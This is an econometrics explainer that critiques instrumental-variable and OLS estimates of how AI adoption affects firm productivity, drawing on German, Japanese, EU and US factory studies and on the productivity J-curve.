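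Measurement error is one reason IV can exceed OLS. Random mistakes in recording adoption bias the OLS estimate towards zero, but this bias is not evidence about which firms adopt. When adoption is a yes-or-no variable, the same mistakes also make IV too high. Suppose again that the data record 20% of adopters as non-adopters and 5% of non-adopters as adopters. The recorded first stage shrinks from 0.28 to 0.21, while the voucher's effect on output is still 0.014, so the IV estimate is 0.067. If management had no effect on output, OLS would give 0.040. IV would then be 1.7 times OLS, even with a perfect instrument and no selection. If only 7% of firms used AI, as in the German survey, IV would be 2.5 times OLS.

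The IV estimate may also reflect firms that gain more than the average adopter. In Suri's study of Kenyan farmers, IV gave a much higher return to hybrid maize than OLS did, although the farmers who planted it were the stronger ones. The instrument was distance to the nearest seller, so the estimate probably reflects farmers who stood to gain a lot from hybrid maize but lived too far from a seller.

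A flawed instrument can have the same effect. Using the first-come, first-served vouchers as the instrument, with a first stage of 0.05, gave an IV estimate of 0.41, compared with 0.175 for OLS. A researcher who trusted the instrument would conclude that OLS was too low by 0.235, when it was too high by 0.125.

Finally, researchers and journals may prefer statistically significant results. If the true effect is 0.05 and the IV standard error is 0.04, an estimate has to exceed 0.078 to be significant at the 5% level. About a quarter of IV estimates would, and their average would be 0.10. OLS estimates with a standard error of 0.01 would nearly all be significant, and their average would be close to 0.05. Even with no bias in either method, the published IV estimates would be about twice the published OLS estimates.

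The size of the gap can help to choose between these explanations, as two studies show.

### German firms: an IV estimate 20 times as large

Czarnitzki and colleagues used instruments because they were concerned that more productive firms are the ones that invest in AI. In that case, a valid instrument should have lowered their estimate. Instead it rose from about 0.055 to about 1.2:

| Method | Effect of AI on log sales | Standard error |
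|---|---|---|
| OLS with controls | 0.055 to 0.057 | 0.029 |
| IV with the same controls | 1.18 to 1.23 | 0.29 |
| IV with entropy balancing | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.16 |

A coefficient of 1.18 means that AI more than triples a firm's sales from the same inputs (e^1.18 is 3.25). With value added as the measure of output, the IV coefficient was 1.60, which means a fivefold increase in value added. For comparison, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

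Czarnitzki and colleagues call the coefficients "somewhat high" and suspect that the IV regression doesn't account for all the differences between firms. They don't conclude that less productive firms adopt AI. They describe their main result as "positive and significant effects" of AI in the working-paper abstract, but as "associations" in the journal abstract.

Several explanations don't fit a gap this large. Chance is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for the IV estimate of 1.18 runs from about 0.6 to 1.7. Measurement error might make IV two or three times as large as OLS, but not 20 times. The LATE could explain the gap only if AI tripled sales at the firms whose adoption the instruments changed. Selective reporting is less plausible in a study that shows so many estimates. But with a standard error of 0.29, any IV estimate below 0.57 would have been insignificant at the 5%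 level, so a significant one had to be at least ten times the OLS estimate.

That leaves the instruments themselves. There were three:

- the number of German firms in the same detailed industry that had introduced AI between 2011 and 2017
- the firm's own average spending on innovation per employee over the same years
- whether resistance inside the firm had stopped, delayed or prevented innovation projects between 2016 and 2018.

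Past innovation spending is the easiest instrument to check. In the first stage, firms that had spent €10,000 more per employee each year were about 3.3 percentage points more likely to use AI. If AI raises sales by 5.5%, that extra adoption should raise these firms' average sales by about 0.2%. An IV estimate of 1.18 implies that they sold about 4% more. Innovation spending includes R&D, new equipment, training, marketing and design, and several years of it could easily raise sales by 4% without any AI.

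Czarnitzki and colleagues argue that past spending has no separate effect because they control for whether the firm does R&D continuously and whether it acquired new technology. But these are yes-or-no variables, so a firm that spends €1,000 per employee on innovation and one that spends €20,000 can give the same answers. The coefficient on continuous R&D also falls from 0.047 in the OLS regression to −0.051 in the corresponding IV regression. The negative coefficient isn't statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if the IV estimate for AI included some of the output that R&D produced.

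Firms that reported staff resistance to new technology were 3.5 percentage points *more* likely to use AI, with the other variables held constant. Czarnitzki and colleagues had chosen resistance as an instrument because it may make a firm reluctant to use AI. But staff can only resist new things if the firm tries them, so the variable may instead identify firms that attempt a lot of innovation, and the instruments were supposed to be unrelated to innovative culture.

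The industry count has a weaker version of the same problem. The regression controls for 17 broad industries, so the instrument relies on differences between more detailed industries within each of them. A later review, *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025), found that German firms were more likely to use AI if they faced rapid technological change, short product life cycles or the threat of new competitors. All three could affect sales directly.

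The instruments passed the standard tests. The first-stage F-statistic was about 17, but in a sample of 5,851 firms, the three instruments together explained only about 1% of the variation in adoption that remained after the controls. Hansen's J test, which checks whether different instruments give similar answers, showed no significant disagreement (p = 0.56 to 0.61). But if all three instruments reflect how innovative a firm is, they will give similar answers that are all wrong.

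The entropy-balanced estimates also suggest that the instruments are flawed. Reweighting the non-users to resemble the AI users made the first-stage coefficients about 2.5 times as large. If the IV estimate came mostly from a direct link between the instruments and sales, it should have fallen by a similar factor, from about 1.2 to about 0.5, and it fell to about 0.3. There is no particular reason to expect a real effect of AI to shrink when the first stage gets stronger. This isn't proof, though, because reweighting also changes which firms the estimate describes. The confidence intervals for these estimates are wide enough to include the OLS estimate of about 0.055.

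As a further check, the study compared sales growth from 2017 to 2018, controlling for growth in inputs. OLS gave 0.012 and IV gave 0.062. The IV estimate measures extra growth in a single year, so it can't be compared directly with the original OLS estimate, which measures a difference in the level of sales, even though the two numbers are close. The IV estimate would also be too high if firms that spend more on innovation grow faster anyway.

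### Japanese firms: executives as instruments

The gap is much smaller in a study of 547 Japanese firms from 2018 to 2023. Kikuchi (2025), in *AI Investment and Firm Productivity*, used the chief executive's age, gender, technical education and experience in technology industries as instruments for AI investment. Chief executives of firms that used AI averaged 48 years old, compared with 54 at other firms, and 43% had a technical degree, compared with 25%.

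OLS gave a coefficient of 0.016 on AI investment and IV gave 0.024. Kikuchi concludes that firms with lower unobserved productivity are more likely to adopt AI, possibly because they have more to gain.

Both regressions include firm fixed effects, which remove any lasting difference in productivity between firms. At most, the comparison could therefore show that firms invest in AI when their productivity is temporarily low, not that generally unproductive firms adopt AI.

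Measurement error alone could explain the gap. If the true effect is 0.024, measurement error would have to shrink the estimate by only a third to produce the OLS figure of 0.016. In the earlier example with firm fixed effects, five years of data and quite accurate records, it shrank the estimate by more than half.

The study's results by firm size also fit poorly with Kikuchi's explanation. The estimated gain was 0.8% for firms with up to 10 employees and 4.2% for those with more than 250. Large firms tend to be more productive, so the firms with the most to gain were probably not the unproductive ones.

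The fixed effects also change what the instruments measure. While a chief executive stays in the job, their age rises by one each year and their degree stays the same. Firm and year effects absorb both, so the IV estimate can only come from firms that replaced their chief executive. But a new chief executive may bring in AI and also fix the delivery schedule. Fixed effects can't separate the effects of these two changes, and neither can instruments that depend on the change of chief executive.

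For the instrument to be valid, a younger or more technical chief executive must affect productivity only through AI. That is hard to believe, because chief executives also set targets, choose managers and decide what to invest in. To support using executives' traits as instruments, Kikuchi cites research by Bertrand and Schoar showing that individual chief executives influence their firms' investment, finances and organisation. This research supports the first stage, but it is also evidence against the exclusion restriction, because it shows other ways executives could affect productivity.

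Even a small direct effect would matter. In the published first stage, a technical education raises AI investment by 0.223, and multiplying this by the IV estimate of 0.024 gives 0.0054. Technically trained chief executives would therefore need to raise productivity by only about 0.5% other than through AI investment to account for the whole IV estimate, and by less than 0.2% to account for the gap with OLS. By comparison, management consulting raised productivity by 17% in the Indian textile trial. The bias could also be downward, if younger executives make more mistakes because they have less experience.

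The study's comparison by age adds to the doubt. AI investment raised productivity by 3.1% at firms whose chief executive was under 50 and by 1.8% where the chief executive was 60 or older. Kikuchi suggests that younger executives may be better at implementing AI or more willing to reorganise the firm around it. If so, a firm that would use AI under either a younger or an older executive is more productive under the younger one, which violates the exclusion restriction because age affects productivity even when adoption stays the same.

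The true uncertainty is also probably larger than the study reports. The standard error rises only from 0.007 for OLS to 0.008 for IV, whereas in the German study it rose tenfold. By the rule of thumb above, a rise this small would require executives' traits to explain about 77% of the variation in AI investment that the controls leave unexplained. In the published first stage, the traits and the controls together explain 37% of all the variation. The comparison is inexact, because that regression has industry effects instead of firm effects and the rule is only approximate. But if the uncertainty is larger than reported, a gap of 0.008 between the IV and OLS estimates could easily be chance.

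Kikuchi also describes 0.024 as a 2.4% gain from adopting AI, but the AI variable is the logarithm of one plus AI spending, and zero for firms without AI, so the gain depends on how much a firm spends. If the data record spending in millions of yen, a firm that spends ¥100 million would gain 0.024 × 4.6 = 0.11 log points, or about 12%.

### When IV is below OLS

When the IV estimate is smaller than the OLS estimate, researchers usually conclude that OLS was biased upward because better firms adopt AI. That conclusion would be correct in the voucher lottery, where IV gives 0.05 and OLS gives 0.175.

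The conclusion drawn when IV is below OLS is somewhat safer than the one drawn when IV is above OLS. If AI has a positive effect, random measurement error lowers OLS but not IV, and a preference for significant results favours high IV estimates. Neither can easily explain an IV estimate below OLS, though the other two explanations still can.

The IV estimate may apply to firms that gain little from AI. Suppose all firms are equally productive without AI, but its effect is 0.12 in well-managed firms and −0.02 in the rest. There is then no selection on level, so OLS gives 0.085, the true average effect on adopters. With the free adviser as the instrument, IV gives 0.02, the true average effect on the firms the adviser persuades to adopt. This pattern is quite likely under the Roy model, because firms that adopt only with help often expect smaller gains than firms that adopt on their own.

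The instrument may also be correlated with bad management. Suppose the government reserves its vouchers for struggling firms, and firms with vouchers are 6 percentage points less likely to be well managed. With a first stage of 0.28, the bias is −0.064. The IV estimate is then −0.014, even though AI raises log output per worker by 0.05 in every firm.

IV may remove only part of the upward bias in OLS. With the first-come, first-served vouchers and a first stage of 0.28, the IV estimate of 0.114 was well below the OLS estimate of 0.175 but still more than twice the true effect.

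### European firms and their American peers

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used a survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union (EU) and 800 in the US, linked to their financial accounts. They matched each EU firm to American firms of the same size and sector with similar innovation, investment, management practices and external finance. They used the share of these American firms that used AI as the instrument for the EU firm's adoption. The IV estimate was that AI raises labour productivity by 4%.

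The idea comes from a 1998 study of finance and growth by Rajan and Zingales, which applied industry characteristics measured in the US to other countries. In a column quoted by a reader of Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers argue that American firms operate under different laws and policies, so their AI adoption should reflect the technology and not conditions specific to Europe.

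Using AI adoption among American manufacturers as an instrument for adoption in Spain deals well with some kinds of endogeneity. A Spanish manufacturer might buy AI after an unusually profitable year or because of a Spanish government subsidy, but neither changes how many American manufacturers use it.

The instrument is a much weaker answer to omitted management quality. A well-managed EU firm is matched with well-managed American peers, and Bick and colleagues found that AI use is closely linked to personnel management practices both within and across countries. The instrument is therefore likely to be higher for well-managed EU firms. The column cites the fact that matched firms were "virtually identical across key observable characteristics" as support for the method. But the more closely the peers resemble the EU firm, the more the instrument reflects that firm's own traits.

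Suppose, as an extreme version of the running example, that the researcher matches each firm with American peers on management quality alone, and that the American firms adopt at the same rates as the firms in the sample. The instrument is then just another measure of management, equal to 0.60 for every well-managed firm and 0.20 for every other firm. Average log output per worker is 0.33 in the first group and 0.01 in the second, and their adoption rates differ by 0.40. The IV estimate is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80, compared with 0.175 for OLS and a true effect of 0.05.

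The actual study matched on several other traits and controlled for country, sector, year and financial variables, and its estimate of 4% is far below 0.80. But even a small remaining link between American peers' AI use and a firm's management quality would matter. Suppose that, after the controls, firms whose American peers mostly use AI are 20 percentage points more likely to use it themselves and 5 percentage points more likely to be well managed. If good management raises log output per worker by 0.15, the bias is 0.15 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.0375, almost the entire 4%.

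Controlling for all the traits used in the matching would remove this link, but it would also remove most of the useful variation in the instrument. The matching selects an EU firm's peers based on its size, sector, innovation, investment, management and finance. Among EU firms with the same values for all six traits, the instrument would differ mainly because of chance in the matching, which can't affect whether a firm uses AI. The method therefore needs at least one trait that affects adoption but not productivity, and none of the six is an obvious candidate.

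*AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the gain in labour productivity to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker, because it found no fall in employment. But firms that invest a lot have more capital per worker with or without AI, and the study matches them with American peers that also invest a lot. If the controls don't fully account for this, the instrument would be related to labour productivity through ordinary equipment.

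The 4% estimate may not reflect AI alone, because the survey question also covers big data analytics and some adopters may use only that. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, and large firms were also the most likely to adopt (45% of firms with more than 250 employees, against 24% of those with 10 to 49). The data include only about 800 American firms, so the same ones must serve as peers for many EU firms, and unusual behaviour by a few of them could affect the estimate.

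An OLS estimate above 4% in these data would be consistent with better European firms adopting more AI, but it wouldn't show that 4% is the true effect. If the instrument still reflects some of the adopters' better management, the true effect is lower than 4%, and OLS is biased upward by more than the gap between the two estimates.

### Regional policies and neighbours' hiring

Some researchers use instruments from outside the firm. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) studies listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022 and uses local governments' AI policies as instruments. It finds that AI skills and assets raised productivity more in fields where patents already combined AI with the field's own technology, and this result held with the instruments.

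A company can't usually decide whether its city adopts an AI policy, so the policy is less closely tied to the company's management than the company's own innovation spending is. But cities don't adopt these policies at random. A city with a strong university and a growing economy may be more likely to have one, and the policy may come with tax cuts or better internet connections that help every local firm. A policy aimed at declining regions would create the opposite bias.

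AI hiring by other firms in the same area raises similar concerns. It may make AI specialists easier to find, which is the intended first stage. But a local boom could lead all the firms to hire and sell more, and competitors that use AI could take a firm's customers. The same objections apply to the German industry count.

Researchers can check such instruments using firms that don't use AI. If a regional policy affects productivity only through AI adoption, it shouldn't be related to productivity among firms that would never adopt. If those firms are also more productive where the policy exists, something other than AI adoption links the policy to productivity.

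The check is easy to get wrong because the instrument changes which firms remain non-adopters. In the voucher lottery, 5 of the 23 non-adopters with vouchers are well managed, compared with 15 of the 37 without vouchers. Average log output per worker is therefore 0.065 among non-adopters with vouchers and 0.122 among those without. A researcher who compared these averages would reject a valid instrument, because the vouchers had led many well-managed firms to adopt AI.

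It is better to choose firms that hardly ever use AI whatever the policy, or years before the tools existed. According to the 2025 review, only 2% of food manufacturers and wholesalers in Germany used AI in 2023. If the productivity of food manufacturers in regions with an AI policy rose by 3% relative to those elsewhere, AI adoption in their own factories could hardly be the reason. Finding no difference would be encouraging, but it wouldn't rule out that the policy also gave software companies cheap offices, which would raise productivity only in industries where AI is common.

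## One study under three methods: AI in US factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of AI on US factories in three ways: with control variables, an instrument and firm fixed effects. The authors expected better-run factories to use more AI, which would make an OLS estimate too high. All three estimates are negative, so a bias in that direction would mean that AI did more harm than OLS suggests.

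### Two sets of data

The main data come from the 2021 edition of the Census Bureau's management survey, which scores factories on monitoring, targets and incentives. The sample has about 28,500 plants, with an average age of 29 years and average employment of 170. New questions covered AI in six functions, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and particular technologies, such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the results concern AI used for recognition and prediction rather than for writing text.

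The study combines the answers into an index of AI use. Its estimates give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in this index, not the difference between users and non-users.

The second data set follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. A separate survey recorded their AI use in 2017, and McElheran and colleagues assume that no firm used AI in 2012. The survey asked only about technologies, not about what plants used them for. This narrower definition of AI use would lower adoption in the 2021 data from 23% to 13%.

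### Adding controls one group at a time

The OLS regressions use log value added, which is roughly sales minus purchased inputs. Each row below keeps the controls from the rows above:

| Controls added | AI coefficient |
|---|---|
| Other data analysis tools | 0.097 |
| IT equipment and cloud spending | 0.078 |
| Number of employees, industry, energy use, whether the firm has other plants | 0.006 |
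| Management practices, education, unions, type of production, headquarters site | −0.004 |
| Age of the plant | −0.003 |
| Capital | −0.013 |

The first two rows don't control for the number of employees, so they don't measure productivity. Large plants produce more and use more AI, and most of the apparent benefit disappears once the regression compares plants of the same size and industry. The next three coefficients, for labour productivity, are all close to zero. The last is for TFP, which was 1.33% lower at plants with one standard deviation more AI use, a difference that is only just significant at the 5% level.

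Plants that use more AI also have more machinery, so without a control for capital, the estimated effect of AI includes some of the machinery's effect on output.

The table gives some support to the idea that OLS is biased upward. Adding management practices, education, unions and several other traits lowered the coefficient by 0.010, and adding capital lowered it by another 0.010. Attenuation can't explain a change from positive to negative. But management practices were added at the same time as the other traits, so it isn't clear how much of the first drop was due to management.

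### Do better-run plants use more AI?

If better-run plants use more AI, as McElheran and colleagues argue, the true effect is more negative than −0.013, so the loss is at least 1.33%, ignoring sampling error.

Their own tables support this only in part. Plants with more structured process management, such as production targets and performance indicators, used more AI (a coefficient of 0.043), but those with more structured people management, such as performance pay and promotion on merit, used less (−0.028). If both scores are in standard deviations, a plant one standard deviation higher on both would have an AI index only 0.015 higher. The British data had a similar split between targets and employment practices.

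The regression already controls for these practices, so they can bias the estimate only through what the scores miss. If the scores mostly miss process management, the bias is probably upward. If they mostly miss people management, and good people management raises output, the bias is downward.

Earlier performance does not support the argument. Growth in value added from 2019 to 2021 was unrelated to AI use, and plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 used less AI, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. The coefficient (−1.5, standard error 0.9) is hard to interpret because the productivity variable is probably not an ordinary log, which would give a far more precise estimate in a sample this large. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, concludes that prior productivity does not predict AI use.

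The paper presents the 2019 result as evidence against reverse causality, since productive plants weren't the ones adopting AI. But the result also weakens the paper's case for upward bias. If less productive plants use more AI, the OLS estimate is too low and the true loss is smaller than 1.33%.

The negative relationship may have another cause. The survey didn't record when each plant started using AI, so some may already have been using it in 2019. If AI lowers productivity, those plants' low productivity in 2019 would be a result of using AI rather than a reason they adopted it.

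The management score dates from 2021, after adoption. If AI made management worse, controlling for the score hides part of the loss.

### An instrument from a question about barriers

The survey asked plant managers what stood in the way of using AI:

| Answer | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43.2% |
| No use for it | 28.4% |
| Lack of AI expertise | 12.3% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9.4% |
| No barriers, AI already widely used | 5.5% |
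| Uncertainty about regulation | 1.0% |

The instrument equals 1 if the manager did not cite lack of AI expertise as a barrier. McElheran and colleagues argue that knowing about AI is different from knowing how to run a factory. Most managers had also been in their jobs for more than five years, so their companies are unlikely to have hired them for their AI skills.

In the first stage, plants that did not report a lack of expertise had an AI index 0.083 standard deviations higher than plants that did. The study describes this as "8% higher AI usage", but the unit is standard deviations. The IV estimate for TFP is −0.587, a loss of 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 65%. The estimate for profits is a loss of $11.3 million per plant, about as much as the average plant earns.

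These effects are very large. The gap in log TFP between US plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles is 0.651, so one standard deviation more AI use would take a plant most of the way from the 90th percentile of its industry to the 10th.

Multiplying the two stages shows how small a difference between plants produced this estimate:

0.0827 standard deviations of AI use × −0.587 log TFP per standard deviation = −0.049 log TFP

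Plants whose managers didn't name expertise therefore had TFP about 5% lower than the others, after controls. If the true effect of AI were the OLS estimate of −0.013, the difference in AI use would account for a TFP gap of only 0.1%. Anything else that made these plants 5% less productive would give nearly the same IV estimate.

Cost is one candidate, named by about 49% of the managers who didn't name expertise. If these managers' plants are short of money and have log TFP 0.10 lower than all other plants, with or without AI, the average difference would be 0.49 × −0.10 = −0.049, which would account for the whole result.

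The first stage has a problem too. The shares in the table add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each manager gave one answer. If so, every manager who answered that AI was already widely used counts as having no lack of expertise. These plants make up about 6% of that group and have an AI index 0.60 higher than other plants, so they would contribute about 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.04 to the first stage, nearly half of it. In those plants, heavy AI use probably led to the answer, whereas the instrument is supposed to capture the effect of expertise on AI use.

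The employment estimate also looks more like a flaw in the instrument than an effect of AI. It implies that one standard deviation more AI use cuts a plant's workforce by 43%. Multiplying by the first stage again shows that this estimate reflects a workforce about 4.5% smaller at plants that didn't report a lack of expertise. Managers of larger plants may be more likely to have looked into AI and found that nobody on site knew how to use it.

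### Three checks on the instrument

McElheran and colleagues tested the instrument in several ways. First, they considered whether a lack of AI expertise might be a sign of a generally incompetent plant. If it were, plants that didn't lack this expertise should be more productive, but their log labour productivity was 0.064 lower. This makes general incompetence an unlikely explanation for the negative estimate. It is not evidence against a link in the other direction, though, because the −0.064 is the first stage multiplied by the IV estimate for labour productivity (0.0827 × −0.775).

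The second check was a placebo in which the instrument was the answer that AI was already widely used. The estimate for labour productivity was +0.065, which isn't statistically significant, so the question about barriers doesn't automatically produce negative estimates. But that answer almost directly measures AI use, so the placebo can't separate AI's effect from the traits of plants that use AI heavily.

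The third check used job shops and single-plant companies, where the instrument shouldn't affect adoption. Job shops make small custom orders and have too little repeated data for most AI, while single-plant companies often lack the scale for it. The instrument was unrelated to AI use in both groups, so if it is valid, it should also be unrelated to their productivity.

| Plants | Difference in log labour productivity | 95% confidence interval |
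|---|---|---|
| All | −0.064 | −0.098 to −0.029 |
| Job shops | −0.021 | −0.082 to 0.039 |
| Single-plant companies | −0.011 | −0.067 to 0.045 |

The differences in the two test groups are small and statistically insignificant, which is encouraging. But both intervals include −0.064, so the check can't rule out a direct link large enough to explain the full result.

### Which plants the 44% describes

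Even with a perfect instrument, the 44% would be a local average treatment effect (LATE). It would apply to plants that use more AI only because their managers see no lack of expertise. McElheran and colleagues estimate that these plants make up about 3% of the sample, and that they are 42% more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised. These plants may have too little good data for AI to work well. The researchers don't consider the estimate representative of digitally advanced plants that would have adopted AI anyway.

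This could explain why the loss is larger than average, but the IV estimate is more than 40 times the OLS estimate. The study's other explanation is measurement error, but to shrink −0.587 to −0.013, random error would have to make up about 98% of the variation in AI use left after controls. That seems too high, given that the Census Bureau tested the questions on plant managers before the survey.

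### Comparing firms with their own past

The fixed-effects estimate uses the second data set. Between 2012 and 2017, log value added fell by 0.019 at firms with one standard deviation more AI use, relative to other firms with the same changes in employment, capital and other inputs. That is a TFP loss of about 2%, which lasting differences in management can't explain.

McElheran and colleagues expected this estimate to be smaller than the IV estimate, for three reasons:

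- Random measurement error usually does more damage when a regression uses changes.
- Firm effects also remove slow-moving traits that may make AI more costly, such as poor digital systems.
- Some firms had already had several years to adjust.

The first reason hardly applies here, because the study sets every firm's AI use in 2012 to zero. The change from 2012 to 2017 equals the recorded level in 2017, so taking the difference removes neither true variation nor error.

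A temporary productivity advantage in 2012 could also produce the result. If 70% of such an advantage carries over from one year to the next, only 17% remains after five years. Adopters that were only about 2% above their normal productivity in 2012 would then fall back by 0.019 even if AI had no effect. Two years of data are too few to check whether adopters were already on a different trend. The bias could equally run the other way, if adopters had a bad year in 2012.

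### The productivity J-curve

The study attributes the losses it finds to the productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls after a firm adopts a major new technology and later rises above its old level. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) developed the theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which firms can use well only after redesigning their work around them.

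In their model, the J-curve is a measurement error. Suppose a factory with 100 workers takes five of them off the production line for a year to write new procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls by about 5%, and so does measured TFP, because nobody counts the procedures as output, even though they are valuable. Once all 100 workers are back on the line, the procedures raise both output and measured TFP by 8%. This overstates the improvement in productivity, because part of the gain is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

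The error can be large. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) adjusted US data for uncounted investments linked to computer hardware and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official measures.

McElheran and colleagues argue that the early losses in factories are mostly real. An AI system might lower output while it tries different machine settings, or a plant might run the old production line alongside the new one in case the AI fails. As evidence, they report that AI use increased the value of half-finished goods and the number of robots, and reduced employment. But all three estimates rely on the instrument, so a direct link between managers' answers and plant size or finances could also explain them.

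The J-curve theory is difficult to refute with economy-wide data, because both an early loss and a long wait for gains fit it. In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI might have a J-curve effect, then added "Maybe not" (Fortune, 2026).

### Growth among the survivors

To examine the rising part of the curve, the study followed firms from 2017 to 2021. One standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over the four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity.

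A gain of 0.3% in four years is small compared with an initial loss of about 2%. At that rate, firms would need more than 20 years to recover, although the two figures measure productivity differently and a J-curve might get steeper later.

Even the direction of the change in labour productivity also seems to depend on the choice of controls. Employment grew faster than revenue, so revenue per worker should have fallen by about 0.4%. The estimate is an increase instead, probably because the regressions for employment, revenue and revenue per worker each control for the 2017 level of their own outcome.

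These figures cover only firms that were still operating in 2021, which introduces survivor selection. Suppose AI has no effect on productivity growth on average, because it adds 0.10 at 50 of 100 adopters and subtracts 0.10 at the other 50. If three of the losers close, the average among the 97 survivors is

(50 × 0.10 − 47 × 0.10) / 97 = 0.003

That is about as large as the study's estimate. If AI instead helped weak firms stay open, the survivors would include more of them, and the bias would be downward. McElheran and colleagues think some upward selection bias probably remains in their growth results.

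The same problem makes the early losses look too small. The panel includes only firms that existed in both 2012 and 2017, so it leaves out a firm that adopted AI in 2014 and went bankrupt in 2016.

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) also found a J-shaped pattern among listed companies. They identified 1,296 adopters from earnings calls and matched each with a similar company that hadn't adopted AI. Before matching, the adopters were larger and faster-growing than other companies. Until late 2022, adopters' growth in revenue per employee was 1.4 percentage points a year lower than that of their matches. Afterwards it was 1.6 points higher, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level.

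The improvement in the later period could come from better tools rather than from early adopters recovering as they began to benefit from their investments. That period includes companies that adopted AI only after ChatGPT appeared, and the technology had changed by then.

### Losses at older plants

Older businesses did worse in both data sets. In the 2012–2017 panel, the estimated effect of AI on log value added is

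0.079 − 0.031 × log(age of the firm)

This is +0.03 for a five-year-old firm, zero at about 13 years, and −0.02 for a 25-year-old firm. An old firm may have more to lose, because its staff have spent years learning to run the existing system well.

The 2021 survey suggests a more specific reason. According to the IV estimates, AI use reduced structured management practices at plants more than 25 years old by 0.83 standard deviations, relative to younger plants. Workers below management level reviewed performance indicators less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. Using the effect of management on productivity from the Indian textile trial, McElheran and colleagues calculate that the decline in these practices lowered TFP by 32%, which explains about half of the 68% total loss at older plants.

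In an April version with the same coefficients, McElheran et al. (2025) put the share at about a third, which is the better figure because percentage losses compound rather than add. A plant that loses 32% of its productivity three times in a row keeps 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 31% of it, a total loss of 69%. One loss of 32% therefore accounts for about a third of a 68% loss, not half.

Both shares depend on the instrument, and the underlying difference is again tiny. Among older plants, management scores were about 0.05 standard deviations lower where the manager didn't name lack of expertise. AI may have displaced some management practices at those plants, or well-run plants may be more likely to notice that they lack AI skills, in which case AI didn't change their management.

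### Gains at a company's other plants

The study also found that AI at a company's other plants raised a plant's labour productivity by about 40%. If that is right, AI could lower productivity at the plant that adopts it and still benefit the company. Comparing the adopting plant with the company's other plants would then overstate the loss, because those plants gained from its AI.

But the instrument for this estimate is the *number* of other plants that reported no lack of expertise. A company with 50 plants will nearly always have more such plants than a company with three, and large companies may be more productive for many other reasons.

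### Which findings depend on the method

The three methods agree on the direction of the early effect, but not on its size. Most of the other findings come from only one method:

| Finding | OLS with controls | Instrument | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower TFP soon after adoption | 1.3% | 44% | 2% |
| Larger losses at older businesses | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| More half-finished goods and robots, fewer workers | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
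| Loss of management practices at older plants | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Gains from AI at the company's other plants | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Faster growth from 2017 to 2021 | Yes, among survivors | Not reported | Not reported |

A small early loss is the best-supported result, because OLS and fixed effects give similar estimates despite using different samples and having different weaknesses. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since one estimate is for plants in 2021 and the other is for firms in 2017, and a standard deviation of AI use isn't the same amount in both.

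The fixed-effects estimate is slightly more negative than the OLS estimate, as expected if better-run businesses adopt more AI. But a gap of 0.005 between such different samples is weak evidence of bias in either direction. Only the IV estimate suggests that OLS is far too high, and a 5% difference between plants that has nothing to do with AI could have produced that result.

Firms that adopt AI today may not suffer the early loss. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms' use of AI is shallow and centres on subscriptions. An office that pays for a chatbot doesn't have to rebuild a production line, so its early loss should be smaller.
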